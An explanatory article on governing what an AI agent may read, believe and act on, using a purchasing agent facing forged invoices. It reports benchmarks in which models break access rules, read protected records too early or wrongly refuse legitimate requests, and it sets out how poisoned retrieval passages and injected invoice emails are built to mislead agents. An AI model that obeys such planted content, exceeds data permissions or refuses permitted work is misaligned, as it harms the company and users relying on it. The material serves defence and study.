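# Controlling what information an AI agent may consult at run time

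## How information reaches an AI agent while it works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The model takes in text and produces text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer, that lets the model read outside data and take actions for a user. An agent that books travel or pays bills has to look up most of the details of its task while it works. Run-time information control is the set of rules and mechanisms that govern whose documents an agent may open and for whom, how far it may rely on what it finds in them, and whether anything it finds may lead it to act. These controls have to go beyond ordinary office administration because strangers, as well as the user and the user's colleagues, can often write what the agent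 reads.

### Weights and context

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text. The weights stay fixed after training and hold what the model learned about the world up to that point. Everything else reaches the model through its context, which is all the text it receives at one step of its work. *ContextLeak* (2026), a paper on how malicious tools can steal this text, sorts it by how long it lasts. Some of it belongs to the current task: the user's request, the conversation so far and the record of what the agent has already done. The rest carries over between tasks, such as stored notes on the user's preferences, documents from a knowledge base and the list of installed tools.

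The developer's instructions take up a small part of an agent's context window. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system prompt (the standing text that sets the agent's role and limits) takes up 10 to 15 per cent of the window in a typical agent, and the history of conversation and actions takes up another 30 to 40 per cent.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department asks a purchasing agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the context as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's instructions, and a user message holds the clerk's request. The harness also gives the model descriptions of the available tools. The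 model reads all of this and either replies in plain language or requests a tool call with particular arguments, such as a search of the inbox for the invoice. The model cannot run the search itself. The harness either blocks the search or runs it and adds the result to the list as a tool message.

That completes one turn. The next turn starts from the whole list, now longer, and the loop continues until the model responds without a tool call. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the same loop and stopping rule in robots and coding agents.

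The harness can decline a call the model requests, and because it is ordinary software, it can apply a fixed rule every time. No such check is built in for what the model reads. Before each turn, the harness joins the list of messages into a single string, so a stranger's invoice reaches the model in the same text as the clerk's request, and only the role markers distinguish the two.

Costa and colleagues also formally define a tool as a function that takes the current state of the outside data, *d*, and some arguments, and returns a new state, *d′*, and a piece of text. Searching an inbox leaves *d′* the same as *d*, so only the text matters, whereas making a payment makes *d′* differ from *d* because money has moved. A tool call like the payment, which has effects outside the agent, is a consequential action.

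For some tasks, the harness can settle every call in advance from the clerk's request alone, so that nothing the agent reads afterwards alters the plan. This isn't possible for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data dependent, where no single sequence of tool calls and final reply is right whatever the data contain. Paying an invoice is data dependent because the amount and the account number are in the documents. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted text, similarly observes that everyday requests leave details open, such as which bill to pay, and that the agent has to fill them in from its context.

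### Retrieval, step by step

A company may hold millions of pages, but an AI agent's context has room for only a few. Retrieval is the procedure for choosing which ones go in. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system still shows the method's parts clearly.

They began by cutting Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all. A small neural network, the document encoder, then turned each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers that serves as coordinates for the passage's meaning. All the vectors together form the index. When a question comes in, a companion network turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system scores each passage *z* against the question *x* by the inner product of the two vectors:

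score(*z*, *x*) = **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)

The system computes the score by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the question's vector were (2, 1), a passage with the vector (3, 1) would score 7 and one with the vector (−1, 2) would score 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries. The system uses an approximate search to avoid computing 21 million products for every question. It keeps the few highest-scoring passages (Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten) and joins their text to the question, making them part of the context.

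The ranking works well at finding text on the right subject. On a fact-checking test, the top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence in 71 per cent of cases, and the top ten included such an article in 90 per cent. But the score depends only on the words of the passage and the question, not on who wrote the passage, when, or whether it is true. A forged passage on the right subject can therefore rank as high as a genuine one. Lewis and colleagues, whose own source was an encyclopedia monitored by many editors, remarked that no external source of knowledge is likely ever to be entirely factual.

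Newer agents do less of their retrieval in a single step before the model starts. Anthropic describes a move towards "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent holds only pointers (file paths, saved queries, web links) and opens documents as it needs them, often alongside some material that the harness loads at the start. What the agent reads at one step, which can be as little as a folder name or a file's date, can then affect where it looks next. This is harder to control than a single search over one index, because the documents don't all arrive at once. *ARGUS* lists the routes by which information can enter: tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills and messages from other agents.

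### Why clean training data does not settle the matter

A developer who vets every page of an agent's training data may still have no control over what the agent believes about an invoice it handles later. An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows that a model's weights may matter little once it can consult documents. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018, and listed 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between those dates. They then asked the same model, with the same weights, who held each position, using each index.

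| | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

Swapping the index changed the model's answers without retraining. That model was tiny by present standards, but larger models also tend to follow a source they are given over what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with a single source and nothing to prompt them to recall a competing answer. Four of them followed the source in roughly 94 to 100 per cent of cases, whether their trained knowledge of the point was weak or strong. However, *DenialRAG* (2026) notes that stronger and more recent models may check a retrieved claim against their training more often, so a passage that merely asserts a wrong answer may not mislead them.

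This offers some reassurance for questions about heads of state but very little for the clerk. A model trained on public text will not have learned the supplier's bank account number, so it has nothing in its weights to check the number against.

Keeping information in a datastore outside the model also makes it easy to correct. *SILO Language Models* (2023) proposed keeping legally risky text out of training and in a separate datastore, because removing an item from the datastore guarantees that it contributes to no later prediction. A data owner, meaning the person or body with authority over a source, can therefore withdraw a document even after the agent has used it. Adding or revising facts in a model's weights requires retraining or rebuilding, as *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out. The guarantee does not cover copies or actions outside the datastore. Deleting a forged invoice,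 for example, does not delete a summary of it in the agent's notes or reverse a payment made because of it.

Lewis and colleagues considered it a merit that their index was "human-writable". It is, because the owner can correct the index in a minute, but anyone else with write access can corrupt it just as quickly.

### Three questions about a document

"Should the agent have access to this document?" runs together several decisions that can come out differently.

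- May this user have this document read for them?
- May it shape what the agent believes?
- May it cause an action?

The company's payroll file is accurate, and an agent could safely rely on it, but the clerk has no right to see colleagues' salaries, so the agent should not open it on the clerk's behalf. By contrast, the clerk may read an email from an unknown sender, and the agent may conclude from it that somebody is asking for money. It is doubtful whether the agent may also conclude that the company owes the money, and the agent should never send money on the basis of the email alone. Permission to read a document does not determine what the agent may conclude from it or do because of it, and a document can be reliable enough to inform a belief but not to justify a payment. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) similarly divide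 an agent's authority into rights over data access, inference, tools and actions. In their scheme, conventional access control, the rules on which user or program may read or change which data, governs only the rights over data access. They call the rest "action control".

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses how to protect stored information from "unauthorized use or modification", two concerns that computer security now calls confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality concerns who may learn a piece of data, while integrity concerns how far anyone may rely on it, which depends on who could have written or altered it. Confidentiality therefore governs what an agent may read, and integrity governs what it may believe or act on, with a higher standard for action. Confidentiality still applies after the agent has read the data. The clerk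 may see the contract, but that does not permit the agent to email it to a rival supplier.

The confidentiality and trustworthiness of data vary independently. Costa and colleagues contrast a corporate database, which is confidential and trusted, with the public web, which is public and untrusted. An inbox is confidential but untrusted, since its messages are private and anyone may have written them. Systems that label data with these properties can check the labels before the agent acts.

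### The confused deputy

An attacker who has no access to a company's payroll file or bank account may be able to reach them through an agent that does. This problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

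No one had broken a rule. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to indicate which it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, a token that names a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for that file to give the compiler.

The purchasing agent is the same kind of deputy. It acts for the clerk, but with whatever access the company has given it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement and payments can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity". A single program may now both approve a supplier and release the money, tasks that used to be split between two employees.

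Hardy's remedy only partly helps here. Tymshare's compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, and the name clearly came from the user. An agent works out the payee from everything in its context. Even if the company properly authorizes it to pay invoices, an email can still influence which invoice it pays and to whom, and a capability for payments will not show that this happened.

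### The purchasing agent and its attacker

Suppose the agent has tools to search and read files, send email and make payments from the company's account. The company has given it one service account that can reach four sources.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it | Use for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contract | Legal department | Legal and accounts staff | Agreed price, bank account, payment terms |
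| Accounts inbox | Anyone who has the address | Accounts staff | The invoice |
| Company wiki | Any employee | Any employee | Payment procedure |
| Payroll file | Payroll staff | Payroll staff | None |

In the basic case, the attacker is an outsider who can send anything to the inbox, as often as they like, including invented invoices, forged correspondence, attachments, and ordinary-looking messages that contain hidden commands (indirect prompt injection). If the outsider has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, the messages also come from the right address. A stronger attacker, who is either a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password, also controls an employee's account and can edit any wiki page.

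Neither attacker can edit the contract or the payroll file, or issue requests as the clerk. Both may know exactly how the agent and its defences work, and both can observe some of what it does, because it may send them a payment or an email. They may want the money or the salary data. They may also just want to mislead the agent into reporting, for example, that the contract price has gone up, so that the clerk acts on the report.

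People already try most of this on human staff. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected a campaign of more than a million emails that carried fake invoices and forged threads between a company's chief executive and the software firm ServiceNow. Smalley (2026) reported in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that the senders wanted accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Agents are now targets as well. Sublime Security, a firm that sells email protection, titled a post of 26 October 2026 "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents".

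The example also assumes, as Costa and colleagues do in their threat model, that the agent's instructions, its model and the descriptions of its tools are sound. This is optimistic for the tool descriptions, because companies install tools that other people wrote, and *ARGUS* counts the descriptions among the routes by which outside text reaches the agent.

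## Permission to read: applying a user's access rights to retrieval

An AI purchasing agent may run under a service account that can open the payroll file, even though the clerk using the agent has no right to see it. If the clerk asks what the warehouse staff earn, a similarity search will rank the payroll passages first because they match the question best. The ranking doesn't depend on access rights, so the system must separately check whether the clerk may read each passage.

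### Lists, roles and attributes

The simplest basis for that check is an access list, which is attached to a file and names the people and programs that may read or change it. A payroll file's list might name three members of the payroll staff. Lists are precise but laborious to maintain, since somebody has to add each new clerk to the list for every file the job requires and remember to remove the name later.

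Under role-based access control, administrators give rights to roles, such as "accounts staff", and then give roles to people, which saves most of the work of setting each person's rights individually. A person with two roles may read whatever either role may read. Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the user and the file, for example by permitting access when both belong to the same project. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes such a rule in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. By default, users may open a resource only if they own it or if their roles, teams or projects match those on the resource.

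According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, deployed systems usually rely on role-based control, verifying the user's identity before any search begins. This check blocks unauthorised users but doesn't determine which passages a legitimate user should get.

Companies mostly write these rules for files, but retrieval returns passages. When a program cuts a file into passages for the index, the access list stays on the file server. Unless the program also copies the file's permissions to every passage, anyone who can search the index can read passages from, for example, the payroll file. Arceo and Narsing therefore have the system tag each incoming file with its owner's attributes, and every passage cut from the file inherits the tag. Such a tag is a confidentiality label, a record of who may learn a piece of data.

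Databases need finer access rules than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks for agents that query business records: whether the user may ask about a particular supplier or customer, whether the user's role covers that area of the business, and which fields the system should mask. A user may be permitted to see only part of an answer, so allowing or refusing the whole request is not enough. A permitted record may also link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which repeats the authorization check at every hop between records.

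### Whose rights the agent should carry

An agent that searches with its own service account recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem. The file server checks only the agent's permission, so it hands over the payroll file even when the user isn't allowed to read it. Arceo and Narsing count this among the standard weaknesses of agent systems.

The remedy is to send the user's identity with every request. In OGX, the company's sign-in system verifies the clerk's identity, and the server translates it into attributes such as team and role. The storage layer then uses these attributes to build its filter, so the search covers only what the clerk may read. The service account is still useful because it limits which systems the agent can reach for any user. A request should succeed only if both the agent and the clerk have the right to make it.

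The agent also doesn't need everything the clerk can read. The clerk can presumably open their own personnel file, which has nothing to do with paying invoices. Under the rule Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, can grant an agent permission for specific actions without giving it permanent access.

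The system also has to keep applying the user's access rights throughout a task. A conversation may run for hours, and passages that the agent fetched in the morning stay in its context after an administrator withdraws the user's access at noon. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorization again at every turn. The same problem arises when one agent hands part of its work to another, which may have wider access than the user. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that keeping permissions intact through such delegation is a security problem distinct from prompt injection.

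Sometimes several people will read the answer. If the clerk asks the agent a question in a channel shared with a contractor, checking only the clerk's rights could expose information the contractor isn't allowed to see. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) gives each remembered item an audience, based on who was present when the agent recorded it, and lets the agent retrieve it only when everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. For example, the agent can't retrieve something it learned alone with Alice when it is talking to a group that includes Bob.

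Where the check runs also matters, because if the loop runs on the user's own machine, a tampered copy of the program can skip the filter and call the search directly. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the loop on the server, so that the user controls what to ask but not how the search proceeds. In their tests, this added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load, so they accept checks on the user's machine when all the tenants trust one another.

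### Before, during or after the search

Arceo and Narsing write the goal of secure retrieval as a set. For a query *q* from a user *u*, the system should return

{ *d* in *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where *D* is the whole collection, θ is a threshold of relevance and *P* is the access policy. The definition leaves open which condition the system tests first, and in practice the order makes a great difference.

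Suppose the clerk asks about late-delivery penalties. The search fetches the ten highest-scoring passages, but the clerk is allowed to read only the fourth and ninth. A filter that runs after the search removes the other eight and passes those two to the model. The passages ranked 11th, 12th and 15th might be directly relevant and open to the clerk, but the search never fetched them.

| When the filter runs | What the clerk's agent gets | Main cost |
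|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The ten best permitted passages | Separate indexes, or a slow scan of everything permitted |
| During the search | Up to ten permitted passages | An index that can apply the filter as it searches |
| After the search | Two passages | Missing results, unless the system fetches many more |

The obvious fix for late filtering is to retrieve more passages. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many are needed using an inflation factor, λ. This is the number of passages in the index divided by the number that the role may read, rounded up. If the clerk may read one passage in five, λ is 5, and the system must examine about 25 candidates to end up with five. If the clerk may read one in a thousand, it must examine 5,000. These figures are optimistic because they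 assume that permitted passages are spread evenly around every question. The clerk will be forbidden to read nearly all the passages close to a question about wages, for example.

The structure of vector indexes makes it hard to filter during the search, which would otherwise be a natural compromise. HNSW, a common type of index, links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one vector and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards vectors closer to the question. It can get stuck before it reaches the permitted vectors if it has to avoid the forbidden ones, but letting it pass through forbidden vectors without returning them wastes computation. Some newer indexes add extra links so that the permitted vectors stay connected to one another.

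Practical advice differs on whether to apply permissions before or after the search. In OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the retriever finds candidate documents first, and the system then either checks each one or fetches the full list of documents the user may read and keeps only the candidates on it. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for applying the policy before the search. Both make the access decision outside the language model, before the model receives any retrieved text.

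### What filtering costs in a shared index

Arceo and Narsing measured the effect of filtering in a multitenant system, where several departments or customers share the same infrastructure. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and had users search for documents belonging to other tenants. Without a filter, 98 to 100 per cent of these attempts returned at least one forbidden passage. In a separate test of the search alone, which used artificial vectors to make different tenants' passages very similar, 52 per cent of unfiltered queries leaked. With filtering, nothing leaked in either test.

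Another test used 90 requests containing text meant to persuade the system to ignore its restrictions. Without the filter, 62 to 80 per cent of them retrieved another tenant's data, but none did with the filter on. This is because the filter depends on the user's attributes, not the wording of the request. The whole check added about 19 milliseconds to requests that took the model several seconds to answer.

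Arceo and Narsing found no leaks, which is not very surprising because they assume that the sign-in system identifies the tenant correctly, the ownership labels are right and the database applies its filters properly. Under those assumptions, only a programming error could have caused a leak, so the experiment is best read as a check on the implementation. The result for recall, the share of relevant permitted passages that the search finds, is more informative. The experiment used sqlite-vec, a small database that could filter only after the search, and fetched five times as many passages as it needed.

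| Passages in the index | Recall in the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Each tenfold increase in the size of the collection cut recall by 90%, because the number of passages fetched stayed proportional to the number requested while the number of other tenants' passages grew. Databases that could apply the filter during the search kept recall at 1.000 at every size. Recall would probably decline less steeply at a company whose documents fall into distinct subjects, but the failure is easy to miss because nobody gets an error message. The purchasing agent may fail to find the supplier's contract and rely on the invoice instead.

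Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on defending retrieval systems, conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite Namboothiri's finding that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1 per cent of queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing's figure of zero, but the two probably counted different things. Arceo and Narsing counted only what the search finally returned. Namboothiri, according to *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, argues that authorization must come before any learned component. Many systems use a second model to re-rank the fetched passages, and if the filter runs after that step, forbidden text reaches the model even though none of it reaches the user.

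### Indexes built around permissions

Giving every role its own index would solve the recall problem, since each search would cover only permitted passages. But it would also duplicate content, so a travel policy that forty roles may read would be stored in forty indexes. Han and colleagues treat this as a tradeoff between storage and search effort, and their method, VEDA, is designed to find a good compromise between one shared index and one index per role.

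VEDA first sorts the passages into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read them. Passages that only accounts staff may read form one block, passages that both accounts and legal staff may read form another, and so on. It then improves the layout by copying or merging blocks. Copying a block into another whose readers may all see it uses extra storage, but those readers can still see every passage in the enlarged block. Merging two blocks uses no extra storage, but the result may include passages that some of its readers may not see. VEDA repeatedly chooses the operation that saves the most search effort for the storage it uses, until it reaches the storage limit or no remaining operation is worthwhile. In a small example with three roles, separate indexes needed 1.5 times the original storage, while a layout with selective copying needed 1.2 times.

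At query time, VEDA first searches the groups in which the user may read everything. It extends its search of a mixed group, where the user may read only some items, only if that group contains a closer match than the weakest of the top results so far. Across three datasets, with each query coming from a single role, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee, two earlier partitioning methods.

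Han and colleagues found that for users who may read most of the collection, such as a chief executive, searching one shared index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient than partitioning. However, partitions also make policy changes easier. Revoking a permission usually affects a few blocks, whereas removing many vectors from one large network can break the links that searches depend on and force a complete rebuild.

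### When the labels are wrong

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, propose a simpler arrangement that keeps the text, vectors and permissions together in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and applies every condition in one query. They compared this with the common practice of keeping vectors and permissions in separate systems, using 50,000 documents, 20 tenants and 1,000 queries. They report that leakage between tenants was 0.2 per cent with separate systems and zero with the single database.

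The 0.2 per cent figure deserves little weight. It represents two queries in a thousand, and both arrangements ran inside PostgreSQL, with separate tables standing in for separate systems. The leaks came from filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri chose to model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real systems leak. A programmer could also forget the filter in the combined design, although they state otherwise, because the query they print includes the permission test as an ordinary condition. PostgreSQL's row-level security is a stronger mechanism, since it attaches the rule to the table and so covers every query a restricted user makes. There is still a case for storing everything together, because it leaves fewer places where permissions and text can become inconsistent.

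Budigi and Sirigiri measured that gap too. In the split arrangement, a document's vector was updated an average of 3.54 milliseconds after its permissions and other metadata. In the combined arrangement, both changes took effect together. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but this was the best case, because both copies were on one machine. If a company copies permissions from its file server to its index once a night, an employee who leaves a project at noon can still retrieve its documents until the next copy runs.

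A filter enforces the labels it is given, even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues cite work in which defences for systems that combine vector search with linked records remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels were randomly wrong. Having a model infer the permissions does not obviously help. In another study they cite, a filter that used AI to judge what each role should see scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken blocks, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

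Deletion can also be incomplete. Many indexes only mark a vector as deleted and keep it until the next rebuild. Liu and colleagues describe research that recovered some of the original text from these vectors, and a defence that prevented this by periodically changing encryption keys. An attacker would need access to the stored index, which the outsider in the purchasing example lacks. Still, a data owner who withdraws a document should know that its vector may remain in the index.

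### What filtering afterwards can reveal

*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, shows that a user can learn what hidden records contain without ever receiving one, whereas the discussion so far has treated filtered-out passages as safe. The paper studies databases that run a query over all the data and then remove what the user may not see. If *Q* is the query, *D* the data and *P* the policy, the user gets *P*(*Q*(*D*)). This output is correct, but the work done to produce it depends on *Q*(*D*), which includes forbidden records.

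In PostgreSQL, this dependence can show up in how long a query takes. The database must apply the policy to every record that matches the query, so a query that matches hidden records takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, even though both return no results. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, it shows up in the ranking scores. These systems give rare words more weight and measure rarity across the whole collection, so the score of a document the user may read depends partly on hidden documents.

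Researchers already knew that these effects could reveal whether the hidden data contained a particular value, and several vendors treated that as a minor weakness. Espiritu and Cash showed that someone with ordinary access who can run flexible queries on the database can use these clues to reconstruct entire hidden rows or the approximate text of hidden documents. They conclude that filtering afterwards is "fundamentally flawed" where a system allows such queries.

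Applying the policy first is the most direct mitigation. PostgreSQL has a feature that forces this order, but it often prevents the database from using its indexes and makes it read the whole table for each query. To recover speed, PostgreSQL exempts operations such as equality and comparison, which have no visible side effects, and that exemption causes the timing difference. Separate indexes remove the cause, because they contain no hidden records that could affect the time or the score. VEDA's merged blocks would not give the same protection, since a search there still passes through forbidden vectors. Restricting the kinds of query users can make limits what they can infer, and withholding ranking scores prevents users from drawing inferences from them. Espiritu and Cash describe their own suggested mitigations as partial.

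A clerk who only chats with an agent probably couldn't detect a timing difference of milliseconds, because the agent's model takes seconds to respond and that delay varies. The risk is greater when users or their programs can call the search tool directly and see its timings and scores. Arceo and Narsing, whose filtered system leaked nothing, explicitly excluded timing attacks from their threat model.

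### Telling the model to respect permissions

A much easier approach would be to give the model the documents and the access rules and tell it to follow the rules. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They took three existing collections of questions that a model must turn into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and added realistic roles with rights to particular columns and operations. Each model received the user's role and permissions in its prompt and had to either write a permitted query or refuse.

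The table gives violation rates for some of the models, as a percentage of all requests. The last row shows how often refusal was the right answer.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 | 29.7 | 25.4 |
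| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| *Requests that called for refusal* | *47* | *65* | *76* |

The Snowflake model, which specializes in writing SQL, violated the rules about as often as a model that never refused anything. The stronger general models did far better on the easy collection but much worse on the hard ones. Violations became more common as questions drew on more tables.

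Fei and colleagues also count as violations the cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns, which gives the user a wrong answer but leaks nothing. In their breakdown for GPT-5-mini on BIRD, about a third of the violations, or 4 to 5 per cent of all requests, touched a forbidden column that really existed. The database itself could have blocked those queries. They recommend that it do so, and present their benchmark as a test of the step before the database check.

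Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results. It lowered the violation rate of DeepSeek's coding model from 49.9 to 40.1 per cent but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7 to 26.8 per cent. With no sign that the forbidden data existed, GPT-5-mini refused less often and correctly guessed the names of hidden columns more often. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of refusal cut its violation rate on Spider from 50 to under 6 per cent, but the model then wrongly refused a fifth of all requests.

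These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better at some of this. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested GPT 6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, among others, on 100 office tasks. Each task had two versions, nearly always with the same request, but a record somewhere in the company's systems made the request legitimate in one version and forbidden in the other. In one task, the agent must pay a new recipient and may open the recipient's bank details only after confirming that the company has verified them. To pass, an agent had to complete the legitimate version and do nothing forbidden in the other.

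The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8 per cent of the pairs, and one version of Gemini 4 passed 59.3 per cent. The Gemini model never took a forbidden action such as a payment, but in 34.3 per cent of the forbidden cases it read a protected record before refusing. GPT 6.2 Astra seldom read too early but refused 31.8 per cent of legitimate requests. Across all the models, 78.3 per cent of violations were premature reads, most of them at the agent's first step. That share partly reflects the choice of tasks, since Zhao and Lin deliberately included many that restrict reading and selected for difficulty.

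On a separate set of tasks, Zhao and Lin gave four models a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the conditions held. On the tasks that restricted reading, success rates rose from 31–86 per cent to 97–100 per cent. So the models could apply a rule once they were pointed to it, but tended not to look for it before opening the record. But somebody who can list the conditions in a checklist can often write them into an attribute-based rule as well. The database would then withhold the bank details until the recipient's status changed to "verified", whatever the agent did first. Zhao and Lin regard the agent's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

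A model's internal activations can also be adjusted according to the user's permission level. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) does this so that the same medical record produces different answers for different staff. In tests on two small models, between 0 and 2.5 per cent of answers still disclosed restricted information. This is a good result for a method that works after the sensitive text has entered the context, and the method may be useful when a document mixes permitted and forbidden details too closely to separate. But if the clerk has no reason to see a payroll file, leaving it out of the context is safer.

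### Permitted documents that do harm

Even if a filter makes no mistakes, a user may be able to infer a forbidden fact by combining permitted ones. Fei and colleagues give the example of a salary column that users in a given role may not read but can estimate from hourly wages and hours worked. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that language models make this easier because they are good at drawing conclusions from scattered fragments. Permission to read confidential text also doesn't determine where that text may go afterwards.

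The more serious gap for the purchasing agent is that access rights restrict who can read a document but don't protect the reader from false or hostile content in it. Zhao and Lin assume throughout that the company's records are trustworthy. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the hostile text came from the person making the request, and the filter could ignore it because it relied on that person's existing access rights. A forged invoice, however, comes from an outsider and arrives in the accounts inbox, which the clerk is allowed to read, so the filter will pass it to the model.

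## False content: how admitted documents change what an agent believes

A forged invoice that gets past the access filter can mislead an agent without containing a command. If the invoice states that the company owes $48,000 for cleaning and the agent believes it, the agent may pay the money as part of its ordinary work. This is the simplest form of context poisoning, in which someone plants content for an agent to read later, aiming to change the agent's beliefs or actions. Most of the experiments test agents that answer questions, because wrong answers are easy to count.

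### Getting retrieved and getting believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, it must score high enough against the target question to be among the few passages the system fetches. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage. For a question *Q*, a wrong answer *R* and a planted passage *P*, the attacker needs both

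*P* ∈ top-*k*(*Q*) and LLM(*Q*, *P*) = *R*

where *k* is the number of passages fetched. The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it almost perfectly but supplies no answer, while a convincing false story may not resemble the question enough to rank.

Zou and colleagues built each passage from two pieces. The first was a false account of about 30 words, such as a report that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote this account, and the researchers had it rewritten until a model that read it gave the wrong answer. The second only had to raise the passage's similarity score, and the text of the question was enough to do that.

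PoisonedRAG planted five passages per question in three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages and asked 100 questions on each. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions received the attacker's answer. On the first collection, the paper also tested the two parts of each planted passage separately, one written to get the passage retrieved and the other to produce the attacker's answer.

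| Planted text | Planted passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False account only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On another collection, the false account ranked well without any help and succeeded every time. An attacker who writes clearly about the right subject may meet the retrieval condition without doing anything more.

However, the headline figure needs qualifying, because the system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read almost nothing else. The experiment shows that models of that period believed false passages that all agreed with each other, but not that a false passage can override true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism, arguing that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones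 among those retrieved.

### Competing with what the model already knows

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a stricter version of the generation condition, in which the passage must override the model's prior knowledge. With newer models, a claim stated without support may not be enough to do this.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) gets around that resistance by presenting the falsehood as news. Its planted document acknowledges the answer the model learned in training, describes an invented event that changed the facts, and attributes the new answer to supposed authorities. The model then only has to conclude that its training is out of date, which is often true and is a main reason for giving it documents. A model that rejected every such update would give outdated answers about anything that had changed since its training.

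This attack needed only one document per question, and that document could change the answer without ranking first. However, the four models tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and worked from a simple prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the large models that companies would use to pay invoices. No model has learned a supplier's bank account number, so only other documents can contradict a forged number.

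### Agents that search repeatedly

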